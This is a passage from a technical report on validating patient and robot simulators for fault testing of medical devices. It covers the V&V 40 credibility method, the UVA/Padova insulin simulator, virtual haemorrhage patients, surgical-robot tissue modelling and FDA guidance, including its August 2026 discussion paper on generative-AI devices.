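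Computers have become much faster since these papers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that cheap simulation has made very large tests possible, but argue that doubts about the test equipment and the judge now matter more. The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much confidence the assessor wants. Littlewood and Strigini reject the common view that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses.

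Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is feasible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

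A newer approach combines test results with other evidence, such as the record of similar products. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad warn that even small correlations between tests can change such results significantly.

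Suppose earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that the hazard rate is at most 1 in 10,000 faulted runs. After 3,000 clean independent runs, a formula that uses this evidence gives at least an 89% chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which doesn't use the earlier evidence, gives 75% when applied to runs instead of hours. But the earlier evidence would have given at least 81% before any testing, so the 3,000 runs raised the guaranteed minimum by only about eight percentage points.

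## Whether the simulated patient and robot can be believed

Engineers have to compare a simulated robot and patient with real ones to find out whether they respond the same way. Medical device makers have a standard method for deciding how much comparison is enough.

### Checking a model

Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, while validation compares its results with real-world data to see whether those equations are the right ones. Suppose a simulator treats bowel tissue as a spring. If halving the simulator's time step changes the force it calculates, the simulator has a verification problem. If the force stays the same but real bowel pushes back twice as hard, it has a validation problem.

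In uncertainty quantification, engineers first estimate how far each input could be from its true value, then calculate how much the result could change. A simulation's credibility is how strongly the evidence supports trusting its predictions for its context of use, meaning its specific role and scope in answering a stated question. A simulator can therefore be credible for one question but not for another.

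Developers often calibrate a model, which means adjusting its parameters until its output matches a set of data, and then present the match as evidence, though it is a weaker kind. Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, count calibration as part of building a model, not as a test of it. They reviewed patient models for devices that automatically control blood pressure, breathing or anaesthesia, and found no clear link between how developers used a model and how thoroughly they had checked it. One model of an anaesthetic gas didn't appear to follow the patient's data outside the periods used for calibration.

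### The V&V 40 method and a frozen force sensor

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, its standard for computer models of medical devices. The standard gives a method for deciding how much evidence a model needs, and FDA guidance applies the same ideas.

Suppose a robot presses a blunt instrument against the bowel. It advances at 5 mm per second until its force sensor reads 2 newtons, and the bowel tears at 6 newtons. The sensor freezes at 1 newton, so the robot keeps advancing. A monitor detects the fault after 200 ms and the robot stops 100 ms later, 1.5 mm further on. A team using V&V 40 would work through these steps:

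1. State the question of interest. Here it is whether the robot halts before it tears the bowel, and the answer will help decide whether the robot is ready for its first patients.
2. Define the context of use. The simulation predicts the highest force on the bowel after a freeze, for this instrument and this speed. Bench tests measure the stopping distance.
3. Judge the model's influence, or how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence. It is high if nobody has tried the same fault on real tissue.
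4. Judge the consequence of a wrong decision. A torn bowel can cause a fatal infection, so this is high too.
5. Combine influence and consequence into a model risk, and use it to set a goal for each of 13 credibility factors, ideally before collecting any data.
6. Gather the evidence and compare it with the goals. If it falls short, improve the model, collect more evidence or rely on the simulation for less.

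The 13 factors break verification, validation and relevance into smaller parts. For the force sensor, the main evidence might look like this:

| What the team needs to know | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the program solve its equations? | The peak force barely changes when the time step is halved |
| Were the tissue samples varied enough? | Bowel from many donors, some of it scarred or inflamed |
| Were the test conditions right? | The instrument presses at 5 mm per second until the tissue tears |
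| Do simulation and experiment agree? | Peak forces differ by less than a limit set beforehand |
| How uncertain is the result? | Runs that vary stiffness and tearing force over their measured ranges |
| Do the experiments apply to patients? | Reasons to expect living bowel to behave like the donor samples |

Uncertainty can change the verdict. If the bowel resists with 2 newtons per millimetre, the force when the robot halts is 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4 newtons, which leaves a margin of 2 newtons. But patients differ. Suppose stiffness has a standard deviation of 0.6 newtons per millimetre and tearing force has one of 1 newton. If both follow a bell curve and vary independently, the standard deviation of the margin is

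√((1.5 × 0.6)² + 1²) ≈ 1.35 newtons

The margin would be negative in about 7% of patients, so a freeze would tear their bowel. A simulation that used only average values would never show an injury.

Parvinian and colleagues suggest that a simple patient model may be enough to test a fallback mode if the simulated disturbance is realistic. In this example, a simple model is enough to test whether the monitor detects the freeze, because detection depends on the sensor signal and the robot's movement. Whether the robot halts soon enough also depends on the tissue, so the model would have to get at least its stiffness and tearing force right.

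### The insulin simulator

The strongest precedent for trusting a simulated patient comes from automated insulin delivery. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a control program calculates a dose and a pump delivers the insulin. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator built at the universities of Virginia and Padova to test control programs for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin.

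The simulator divides the body into compartments and calculates how glucose and insulin move between them. For glucose in the blood, the equation is

change = liver output + absorbed food − use by brain and red blood cells − loss in urine − net flow into other tissues

The brain and red blood cells use glucose at a constant rate. Muscle and fat take up more when insulin rises, while the liver releases less. Insulin from the pump takes time to reach the blood, so the controller detects the effect of each dose late. The model has 26 adjustable parameters, and each set of values defines one virtual patient.

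The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. According to Visentin's doctoral thesis, the researchers fitted the model to data from 204 healthy people. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that reliable parameter distributions were available at the time only for adults without diabetes. The developers kept the variation between people and shifted the averages to represent diabetes. They raised insulin sensitivity to represent children and lowered it to represent adolescents.

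The developers compared how much a unit of insulin lowered glucose in virtual and real patients. The simulator reproduced glucose traces from children with diabetes and from adults in whom researchers had deliberately induced moderately low glucose. It also reproduced a known problem, in which one type of controller gives too much insulin after a meal and glucose drops too low a few hours later.

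### Simulated sensor errors and failures

The simulated glucose sensor has three sources of error: the delay before changes in blood glucose reach the fluid under the skin, a calibration error, and noise in which each error resembles the previous one. This resemblance matters because a controller responds very differently to brief and persistent errors. The average of 12 readings in an hour, with independent errors of about 0.6 millimoles per litre, is off by only about 0.17. If the sensor instead reads 0.6 too high for the whole hour, the average is off by 0.6 and the controller may deliver too much insulin.

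Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. Errors of more than 1.7 millimoles per litre made up 2.3% of the real readings and 2.8% of the simulated ones, and the difference between the two distributions was not statistically significant. But this comparison pools all the errors, so it doesn't show how long each one lasts. A sensor with scattered errors would produce the same percentages as one with the same errors bunched together.

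The researchers also simulated a pump that jams at its maximum rate and empties its 300-unit reservoir into the patient. Glucose fell from 6.1 to 3.9 millimoles per litre in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, but took more than two hours to fall that far in one with low sensitivity. Researchers could not run this test on a person, and the result gives engineers a time limit for an alarm.

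*Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (Elleri, Dunger and Hovorka, 2011) describes the use of a different simulator, developed at Cambridge University, to study sensor dropouts, large calibration errors, meals that the patient doesn't report, and lost communication between devices. The paper presents the simulator as a way to examine rare but potentially harmful events.

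If a glucose sensor reads 20% too high, a controller aiming for 6.0 millimoles per litre will hold the patient at 5.0, and an alarm set to sound at 3.9 won't sound until the true value falls to 3.25. This calibration error pushes the virtual patient towards low glucose, so the simulation is useful only if the patient model is accurate in that range.

### What the FDA accepted

In January 2008, the FDA accepted the Virginia and Padova simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing control programs. In April, it allowed a clinical trial of an automated insulin system based on simulated tests alone. Kovatchev and colleagues argued that 300 varied virtual patients represent differences between people better than a small group of animals does. The simulator therefore only had to be a better guide than a few animals, a much lower standard than replacing patients.

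*Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, reports that the simulator took less than two seconds to simulate a day of treatment, so a developer could test all 300 virtual patients in about ten minutes.

The acceptance covered only certain preclinical experiments. The developers warned that it was premature to claim FDA approval and that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good performance in patients. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* nevertheless described the original simulator as FDA-approved, and tested a controller on 20 virtual patients from an open-source version. A rewritten version needs its own verification, because an error in copying one equation could change every result.

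### What patients revealed about the simulator

Closed-loop trials on patients recorded low glucose much more often than the 2008 simulator had predicted, according to Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* also says that the simulator underestimated low glucose. This was a serious weakness because low glucose is the most immediate danger of giving too much insulin.

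The 2013 version changed the equations for low glucose so that insulin's effect strengthens as glucose falls below the patient's usual level, up to a maximum at 3.3 millimoles per litre. The developers also added glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose. In the jammed-pump test, the stronger insulin effect would speed up the fall in glucose and glucagon would slow it, so the 37.5-minute figure might not hold in the newer version.

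To check the insulin change, Dalla Man and colleagues used data from an experiment in which researchers lowered the glucose of 32 people with diabetes to 2.8 millimoles per litre. They fitted a simplified model to the readings taken before glucose fell to 3.3, then predicted the rest. As they expected, the predictions were too low, because the simplified model left out the body's defences against low glucose. This is weak validation, because the data didn't separately measure the size of those defences.

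The 2014 comparison found that the simulator matched glucose traces from a clinical trial, but the 2008 and 2013 versions gave the same glucose curve for the same meal at breakfast, lunch or dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Real patients respond differently at different times of day, and their glucose often rises around dawn. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018), Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues added both effects and extended the simulator's range of validity from one meal to one day. A sensor failure lasting several days would still fall outside that range.

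A controller can work well in clinical trials even if the model used to help design it was poor, because feedback corrects for many differences between the model and the patient. Elleri and colleagues report that overnight automated insulin delivery raised the time adults spent in the target glucose range from 50% to 76%, but this result doesn't necessarily validate the simulator. When the sensor fails, feedback may no longer correct for these differences, so they matter more.

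A stricter check used data from 211 intensive-care patients in a Belgian trial, where one group had a glucose target of 4.4 to 6.1 millimoles per litre and another had a target of 7.8 to 10.0. Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control*, tested whether virtual patients depend too heavily on the treatment that produced their data. They built virtual patients from each group and gave them the other group's treatment. *Validation of a virtual patient and virtual trials method*, which reports the same analysis, puts the results within 1 to 10% of the clinical data. This is much better evidence than a good fit to one treatment, but neither treatment involved a controller acting on a false reading.

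### Virtual patients who are losing blood

Fluid resuscitation replaces blood volume lost through bleeding. An automated system could measure blood pressure and adjust the infusion, but too little fluid deprives the organs of blood and too much can cause fluid to build up in the lungs. FDA scientists and university partners have developed models for testing such systems.

Pathmanathan and colleagues describe four ways to create virtual patients. Developers can fit a model to each real patient, alter those fitted models to add a disease, or estimate how the fitted parameters vary and draw new combinations. They can also draw parameters from published ranges. Developers who use published ranges usually treat the parameters as independent, because publications rarely report how parameters vary together. A virtual patient could therefore have a child's weight and an adult's blood volume.

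Bighamian, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy assessment methods for physiological model selection*, compared two models of blood volume. In the simpler one, the share of infused fluid that eventually stays in the blood is

1 ÷ (1 + α)

If α is 2, a third of each litre of fluid stays in the blood and the rest moves into the surrounding tissue. In the simpler model, this share is fixed. In the body, more fluid moves into the tissue when blood volume is already high, so in the refined model the share changes over time.

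The data came from 16 experiments on 11 sheep, which lost blood and then received fluid. The refined model reduced the typical fitting error by 9%. Extra parameters nearly always improve a fit, so the researchers also used a score that penalises them. The two models had similar scores, which suggested that the refined model wasn't just fitting noise.

The refined model better predicted the response to a bleed and the whole course of an experiment left out of the calibration. More of the measurements fell within its predicted range. The width of that range also matters, because a range as wide as two to eight litres would contain nearly every measurement.

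Prediction matters because a controller can take the patient outside the conditions in the calibration data. If a pressure sensor reads too low and the controller keeps infusing fluid, blood volume may rise well above any level the sheep reached. In the simpler model, the same share of fluid would still move into the tissue, so the model could understate the swelling.

### How an average patient can mislead

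A model that fits average data can also hide an unstable controller. Suppose a device corrects blood pressure once a minute by adjusting a drug, and it expects every patient to have the average response. If a patient's response is *g* times the average, an error *e* becomes

(1 − *g*) × *e*

after one correction. Three patients have values of 0.4, 0.4 and 2.2, which average 1. In a simulation of the average patient, the device removes the whole error in one minute. In the third patient, a pressure 10 mmHg too low becomes 12 mmHg too high, then 14.4 mmHg too low, and the swings keep growing. The average patient passes the test and one patient in three is in danger.

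In *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* (2024), Chalumuri, Arabidarrehdor and colleagues tested whether a virtual population was varied enough. Their model calculates blood volume, heart rate, blood pressure and other variables. They estimated 22 parameters for each of 27 experiments on 22 sheep and generated virtual subjects from the results. They then looked for virtual subjects that matched 12 pigs from a different experiment, in which the anaesthetised animals lost blood until their blood pressure fell to 40 mmHg.

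The closest virtual subject to each pig had an average normalised error below 11.9%, which is encouraging given the different species and harsher bleed. But the researchers picked the closest match after seeing the pig's data, so the figure shows that the population contained a similar subject without showing that anyone could have predicted the pig's response. A large enough population will contain a match for almost any response, and some of those matches may be subjects that could never exist. Testers also need to check that the other virtual subjects are plausible, because otherwise a controller may fail on patients who could not exist.

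### Why surgery is harder

The 2008 glucose model has 13 equations, and its main output is a single number that changes over minutes, so a timing error of one minute would hardly matter in the jammed-pump test. But in the earlier example of a frozen position reading, the instrument reached the injury limit in 250 ms, so an error of 50 ms could determine whether the patient was hurt.

Cutting changes the structure of the model. Tissue that was continuous now has two edges, which may pull apart, bleed or fold over the instrument. Each cut determines what the robot encounters next, so a small early error can change the rest of the operation. Bleeding depends on the vessel and the blood pressure, and it affects the patient and the camera image.

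When a simulated instrument touches tissue, small position errors cause large force errors. If the bowel's stiffness is 2 newtons per millimetre, placing it 1 mm too far away lowers the calculated force by 2 newtons. The same mistake would have a far larger effect against bone. Tissue also varies between patients and within one organ, especially where earlier surgery has left scars.

Simulated camera images are hard to validate because a robot's software may respond to details that people ignore, such as glare on wet tissue. An image that looks real to a surgeon may still cause the robot to make the wrong movement. A better check is to give the software real and simulated images of the same scene and compare its commands.

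Aycock, Battisti and colleagues (2024), in *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials*, recommend checking each part of a simulated trial before the whole. The parts include the device, the patient, the contact between them, the clinician's decisions and the link between physical results and clinical outcomes. Checking them separately helps catch errors that cancel out when the parts are combined.

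In the frozen force sensor example, suppose the simulated robot stops in half the real distance and the simulated bowel is twice as stiff as real bowel. The force when the robot halts is still 4 newtons, so checking only the final force would not reveal either error. If scarring then adds 2 newtons per millimetre to the stiffness of both the real and simulated bowel, the real force rises to 7 newtons and tears the bowel, while the simulated force rises only to 5.5. Measuring stopping distance and stiffness separately would have exposed both errors.

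### Why validation is weakest under faults

Most data on tissue are collected when nothing has gone wrong, because surgeons try not to press hard enough to tear the bowel. A sensor fault drives the robot into the conditions where data are scarcest.

A model can be accurate in normal use and badly wrong after a fault. Many tissues become stiffer as they stretch. Suppose the true force at a depth of *x* millimetres is

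2*x* + 0.3*x*³

and the simulator uses only 2*x*. Up to the robot's normal limit of 2 newtons, the simulator is never off by more than about 0.2 newtons. After the sensor freezes at 1 newton and the robot travels another 1.5 mm, the simulator predicts a force of about 4 newtons. The true force is about 6.3, and the bowel tears. No amount of validation in normal use would have revealed the problem.

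The insulin simulator had a similar weakness at low glucose. Its developers had compared it with clinical data, but the problem became clear only in trials on patients. Those patients had staff watching them and sugar within reach. A surgical team has much less time to recover from a mistaken prediction about an artery.

Models of surgeons are limited by the same shortage of data, because recordings of routine operations don't show how a surgeon reacts when a robotic arm stops responding.

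### Measuring the gap on real tissue

The gap between simulation and reality varies. When Zbinden and colleagues compared a simulator with a real da Vinci research robot, the simulator's overestimate of success more than doubled when its training data left out failures. Testers therefore can't correct a fault test's result by subtracting a fixed amount.

Engineers can measure the gap between simulator and reality under faults with bench tests. For example, they can freeze the force sensor's signal on a real robot while the robot presses on animal tissue, with a second sensor underneath to record the true force. They can continue until the tissue tears, which gives them measurements they can't take from patients, and repeat the test at different speeds and stiffnesses. They should write down the simulator's prediction before each test so that they can't adjust the model to match the result.

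Cadavers add human anatomy, realistic access and a real camera view. Testers can use them to check whether an arm can reach its safe position or whether an organ blocks a tracker. But cadavers don't breathe or bleed as patients do, and tissue changes after death, particularly if it has been embalmed. Live animals avoid the first problem and the changes after death, though their anatomy differs from ours and for ethical reasons only a small number can be used.

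A few physical tests can expose a poor simulator more easily than they can confirm a good one. If the simulation and the bench test give the same pass-or-fail result in all 20 cases, the simulator could still be wrong in up to about 14% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. Testers learn more by comparing forces as well as pass-or-fail results, and by choosing cases close to the injury limit, where a small error would change the result.

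Testers can then tighten the pass criterion to allow for the measured error. If real forces on the bench exceed the simulated ones by up to 1.5 newtons, the simulated force should stay below 4.5 newtons to protect bowel that tears at 6 newtons. A run that halts at 4 newtons still passes, but its margin falls from 2 newtons to 0.5. The 1.5-newton allowance may be too small for stiffer bowel or higher speeds than the bench tests covered.

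## How regulators treat simulation as evidence

A device's maker judges its simulator first, but outside reviewers decide whether the evidence is good enough for the device to go on sale. The FDA's fullest advice on simulated sensor faults is probably its 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop devices, which measure a body variable and automatically adjust a treatment to control it. These devices include insulin pumps, ventilators that set their own oxygen level, and systems that infuse an anaesthetic according to the patient's brain activity.

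The guidance is not law. FDA uses "should" for recommendations and "must" for binding rules. A maker can take another approach to a recommendation if that approach satisfies the statute. But it must verify and validate its design, for example, and must follow federal laboratory rules when it studies safety in animals.

### What FDA asks of closed-loop devices

The FDA recommends that makers measure a sensor's accuracy, delay, drift and update rate across the range the device will use, and identify anything in the intended setting that could disturb the sensor. In automated anaesthesia, for example, muscle relaxants and electric cutting tools can affect the brain-activity reading that controls the dose.

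Makers should also consider how the control software responds to a poor or missing signal. Many sensors check their own signal quality, but the check is useful only if its result reaches the controller. An oximeter might show a weak-signal warning on its own screen while still sending the last good reading to the ventilator.

FDA recommends that manufacturers using a sensor already on the market check its recalls and incident reports, and set up a process to notice when the supplier changes it.

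The FDA's fault list includes any single fault and possible interactions between faults. The agency says manufacturers should show that the finished device responds as intended to disturbances such as sensor noise and dropout. They should design the test scenarios using a structured method that covers the worst clinically relevant conditions. The FDA does not specify a number of runs or a failure rate.

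A fallback mode that relies on a person has to allow for that person's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and the maker should verify that users can do what it requires. FDA also suggests fixed limits on treatment, such as a maximum total dose or an oxygen level that never drops below the 21% in ordinary air. These limits reduce the harm from faults that no monitor detects. If a pump can deliver at most 3 units of insulin an hour, a glucose sensor stuck on a high reading can't make it deliver 10.

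The FDA also recommends that the labelling describe the patient conditions, settings and disturbances, including sensor noise, under which the maker validated the device. A hospital could then see whether the maker had tested a sensor dropout of five seconds or five minutes.

### The role of each kind of test

| Method | What it offers | What FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical analysis | Limits on stability without running a simulation | State the simplifying assumptions and how the safety features make up for them |
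| Entirely virtual test | Many patients, faults and device variations | Support the credibility of each model and of the whole system |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Real device hardware running in real time | Measure the accuracy and delay of the test equipment |
| Animal test | Factors that analysis, bench tests and clinical studies can't evaluate | Justify the species and explain how it differs from people |

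The instrument with the delayed sensor shows what analysis can do. Its software removed 10% of the remaining distance every 10 ms, which is a rate of about 10 per second. For a continuous version of that rule, the longest delay before the swings start to grow is

π ÷ (2 × rate)

This gives 157 ms, which fits the simulated runs, where the swings died out at 150 ms and grew at 160 ms. But the formula assumes that the motor always delivers the commanded speed and that the instrument touches nothing. A simulation can include a motor that reaches its limit or a tip that catches on tissue.

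The FDA wants the delays of hardware test equipment measured because they add to the robot's own delay during a test. If the equipment that feeds simulated readings to the robot adds 10 ms, a robot with a real delay of 150 ms will fail as if its delay were 160 ms.

FDA acknowledges that manufacturers may be unable to test every relevant situation in animals or patients. It allows simulation with a patient model to supplement those studies or serve as an alternative. The agency also supports replacing animal tests where feasible, and offers to consider whether another method is equivalent to an animal test. These policies allow a case like the one made for the insulin simulator, but each manufacturer has to make its own.

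FDA says that the patient model used to test a device will generally differ from the one used to design it. Suppose designers assume that insulin takes 50 minutes to act, and testers use the same figure in their virtual patient. The controller will do well in the test even if insulin takes 80 minutes in real patients, because the design and the test rely on the same wrong figure.

The guidance gives no specific advice on designing clinical studies, but it recommends that, if a study takes place, makers collect data on how users respond when a fault occurs and the device enters a fallback mode.

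This guidance normally doesn't cover autonomous surgical robots, because they control the position of an instrument or the force on it rather than a body variable such as blood pressure. A robot's maker could use the methods, but would have to adapt much of the advice to tissue that moves, tears and bleeds.

Machine learning is a second gap. FDA says the guidance isn't meant to give specific recommendations on it, and advises makers to discuss their design and test plan with the agency. Makers should still describe the model, its training, and how well the patients in the data represent the intended patients. That description would help a reviewer spot missing patient groups, but it wouldn't show what a learned policy does when its image freezes.

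### FDA's guidance on simulation credibility

In November 2023, FDA finalised *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, which applies to medical devices generally. It builds on V&V 40 but allows more kinds of evidence, because makers often want to reuse a model whose earlier tests did not follow that standard.

The guidance sorts evidence into eight categories, including checks of the code, comparisons with bench tests or data from living subjects, and comparisons between a virtual population and a real one. Calibration results count as evidence, but FDA keeps them separate from validation. Another category is "emergent behaviour", where a model reproduces a known effect that nobody built into it. The insulin simulator did something close to this when it reproduced low glucose after meals.

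A maker can assess its planned evidence before collecting it, then assess whether the results are good enough. The early assessment is useful for fault tests. If the plan includes no measurements of tissue pressed beyond the robot's normal force limit, a reviewer can object before anyone spends a year on the simulation.

The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, but not standalone models learned from data. It would apply to a simulator that calculates how bowel resists pressure, but not to a generative simulator that predicts the next video frame. A manufacturer that wanted to simulate a frozen camera in a generative simulator would have to agree with FDA on another way to establish the simulator's credibility.

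### The single-fault principle

IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment, requires a device to remain free of unacceptable risk when a single protection fails or a single abnormal condition occurs. Manufacturers use a risk analysis to choose which component failures to simulate, physically or on paper, and consider them one at a time.

A device can meet the requirement with one protection that is extremely unlikely to fail, or with two if someone will discover the failure of the first before the second is likely to fail. In the earlier example of a robot joint, the main sensor and the backup each fail independently in one operation in 10,000. They fail together once in 100 million operations, but only if the robot checks both before every operation. If technicians check the backup only every 500 operations, about 2.5% of operations will take place with a backup that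 has failed unnoticed. The main sensor then fails with no working backup about once in 400,000 operations, or 250 times as often.

Testers should therefore disable only the backup and check whether the robot reports the failure. The arm still moves normally without the backup, so a test that checks only for dangerous movement would pass the robot even if it reported nothing.

A "single fault" can also involve more than one wrong sensor reading. If one fault inevitably causes another, they count as one under the standard. On that interpretation, a bent mounting that shifts both a sensor and its backup is a single fault, and the device has to handle it. Smoke during cutting is arguably not a fault, since it is part of normal use. Freezing an encoder while smoke obscures the camera image would then be a single-fault test, even though two of the robot's sensors are giving poor information.

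The principle is less helpful for learned software, which can do something dangerous even when every component is working. A blurred image that leads a policy to cut the wrong duct might count as an abnormal condition, but the standard's method starts from a list of parts and protections that doesn't include the policy's mistake.

Two related standards apply the general one to particular devices:

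- IEC 60601-1-10 covers physiologic closed-loop controllers. FDA recommends its clauses on disturbances, fallback modes, alarms and logging. It also contains measures of response, such as how far a controlled variable overshoots its target and how long it takes to settle.
- IEC 80601-2-77 covers robotically assisted surgical equipment, including hazards from movement of the arms.

The IEC technical report that describes autonomy by four functions is guidance for people who write and use standards. It contains no tests that a robot can pass or fail.

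Standards are generally voluntary, although following one that a regulator recognises is often the easiest way to show that a device meets the law. A law can also make a standard binding by adopting it. Since 2 February 2026, US quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for how device makers manage quality, according to an FDA notice added to the closed-loop guidance.

### The US draft on surgical robots

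In a July 2015 document carried by FDAnews, the robots then on sale are called "robotically-assisted" because none performed minimally invasive tasks autonomously. FDA kept that term in its September 2026 draft guidance. The subject of that guidance had been on the "under construction" list in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, below the topics the agency ranked as priorities.

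The draft sets out what makers should include when they apply to sell a surgical robot. According to Kelly, its 50 pages contain criteria for system stability and latency, instrument motion and position control, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training. Simulated sensor faults could provide evidence on several of these topics, including latency (a late endoscope image), position control (a biased encoder) and visualisation (a frozen camera).

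FDA's draft recommendations for robotic surgical systems do not cover autonomous robots. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) describes the covered devices as teleoperated, software-controlled systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. The draft also excludes robotic catheters and systems with a console outside the operating room. FDA adds that some recommendations may be relevant to autonomous and remote robots.

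It is unclear how this applies to robots that mill bone according to a plan under a surgeon's supervision. The surgeon doesn't steer them, so "teleoperated" describes them badly. FDA could clarify this with one sentence in the final version.

Industry and patient groups that commented on the draft raised questions about animal testing and simulation, and asked FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements and align the draft with its other guidance, according to RAPS. The comments could lead to more simulated evidence or to stricter conditions on it, because a request to explain how FDA evaluates simulation is not a request to accept it in place of animals. If FDA aligned the draft by applying its existing credibility guidance to surgical robots, makers wouldn't face two sets of expectations for the same simulator.

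The draft is not binding, and the final version will not be either. Manufacturers can use the draft now to anticipate what reviewers may ask, but the criteria could change.

### The December 2026 workshop

FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited makers, clinicians, patients and the public to share their experience at the workshop on 2 and 3 December, to improve the agency's understanding of benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations and future policy among the planned topics. Agreement on terminology alone would be useful, because sources grade the same robot so differently.

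The page announcing the workshop also has a notice that federal agencies are replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, under Executive Order 14434. Both terms may appear on FDA pages, and the new name does not mean that a device is more capable.

Autonomous surgical robots are receiving funding before regulators have written specific rules for them. Medmarc reports that in August 2026 the US health research agency ARPA-H announced up to $175.3 million over five years for such robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

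Even without specific guidance, the maker of a surgical robot needs FDA's permission to sell it, and normally needs permission to try a high-risk device on patients first. Simulated fault tests could be most useful at that earlier stage. FDA notes that many of its recommendations for closed-loop devices can support the safety case for a clinical study, and the first insulin trial that relied on simulation shows that such a case can succeed. Reviewers of a surgical robot would have to decide for themselves which faults to ask the maker to test and how much validation to ask for.

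### Rules for diagnostic AI in the United States

Some requirements are already binding for retinal software like IDx-DR. When FDA created a category for it in 2018, the agency attached special controls, which are legal conditions for that type of device. The controls require clinical performance data under the expected conditions of use, including how much results vary with the operator and the camera. A maker can't meet that requirement by blurring stored images, because blurring wouldn't reveal the effects of staff and cameras that the German study found.

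FDA's broader guidance on AI devices has moved slowly. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled software throughout its life, from development data and testing to monitoring after sale. The draft imposes no duties. MedTech Dive reported that the final version was on the "B-list" for fiscal 2026, which meant FDA could finish it if resources allowed. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026.

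Updates have a clearer legal basis. Since 2022, US law has let FDA authorise planned changes to a device in advance, based on a plan that describes what the maker may change and how it will test each change. A maker could include its full set of degraded-image tests in that plan and repeat them before every update, which would help show that the software in use is the version that was tested.

### The proposed competency assessment

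In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose any expectations for evidence. FDA asked 26 questions and took comments until 19 October.

One idea, described in Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), is to judge risk on two scales: how far and how independently the device acts, and the consequences of relying on a wrong output. An agent that orders treatment by itself would score high on the first scale, but its score on the second would depend on the treatment.

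Another idea is to test such devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. Nobody examines a doctor on every case that may turn up, and a device that accepts free text and images has too many possible inputs to test them all. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages:

1. Benchmarking tests the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and ability to generalise, without patients. Mintz adds that agents would also face tests of carrying out tasks with several steps.
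2. Clinical confirmation checks that the device works under real or clinically representative conditions.

Tests with degraded inputs would fit into the benchmarking stage, under safety behaviour. But makers would have to report those results separately, because a good overall score can hide failures on degraded cases, as in the screening example.

The comparison with doctors also has a weakness. An examiner can assume that a doctor who reads heart traces well will also notice when a trace has the wrong patient's name on it, because people usually have both abilities, but an AI agent may have only the first. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, injected faults often made agents fail tasks they could otherwise complete. A competency assessment can leave out most inputs only if success on the tested ones predicts success on the rest, and that needs evidence for each kind of fault.

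For the second stage, Mondaq lists methods ranging from evaluation on old patient data to a prospective clinical study. One of them, shadow deployment, is a replay test on live data, in which the device runs alongside normal care but nobody acts on its output. This suits software that reads one image, and the test would include the real smears and cataracts seen in a working clinic. It suits an agent less well, because nobody carries out the tests the agent orders, so it never receives their results. Another listed method, conversations with actors who play patients, would at least let the agent's questions affect the answers.

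The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including repeated benchmarks and clinician review of a sample of cases. Random samples would rarely catch silent failures from bad inputs. If one result in 5,000 is wrong for that reason, a device that gives 50,000 results will make about ten such errors, and reviewers who check a random 2% have an 18% chance of seeing at least one. They would do better to concentrate on poor images and on results that later tests contradict.

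Lawyers disagree somewhat about how large a change this would be. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that the approach would almost certainly need new legislation. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) emphasises that FDA expects to keep its existing risk-based approach, and quotes Rick Abramson, director of the agency's digital health centre, as saying the goal is "formal policy guidance". Both could be right if FDA starts with guidance that fits current law and leaves the larger changes to Congress.

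### European Union

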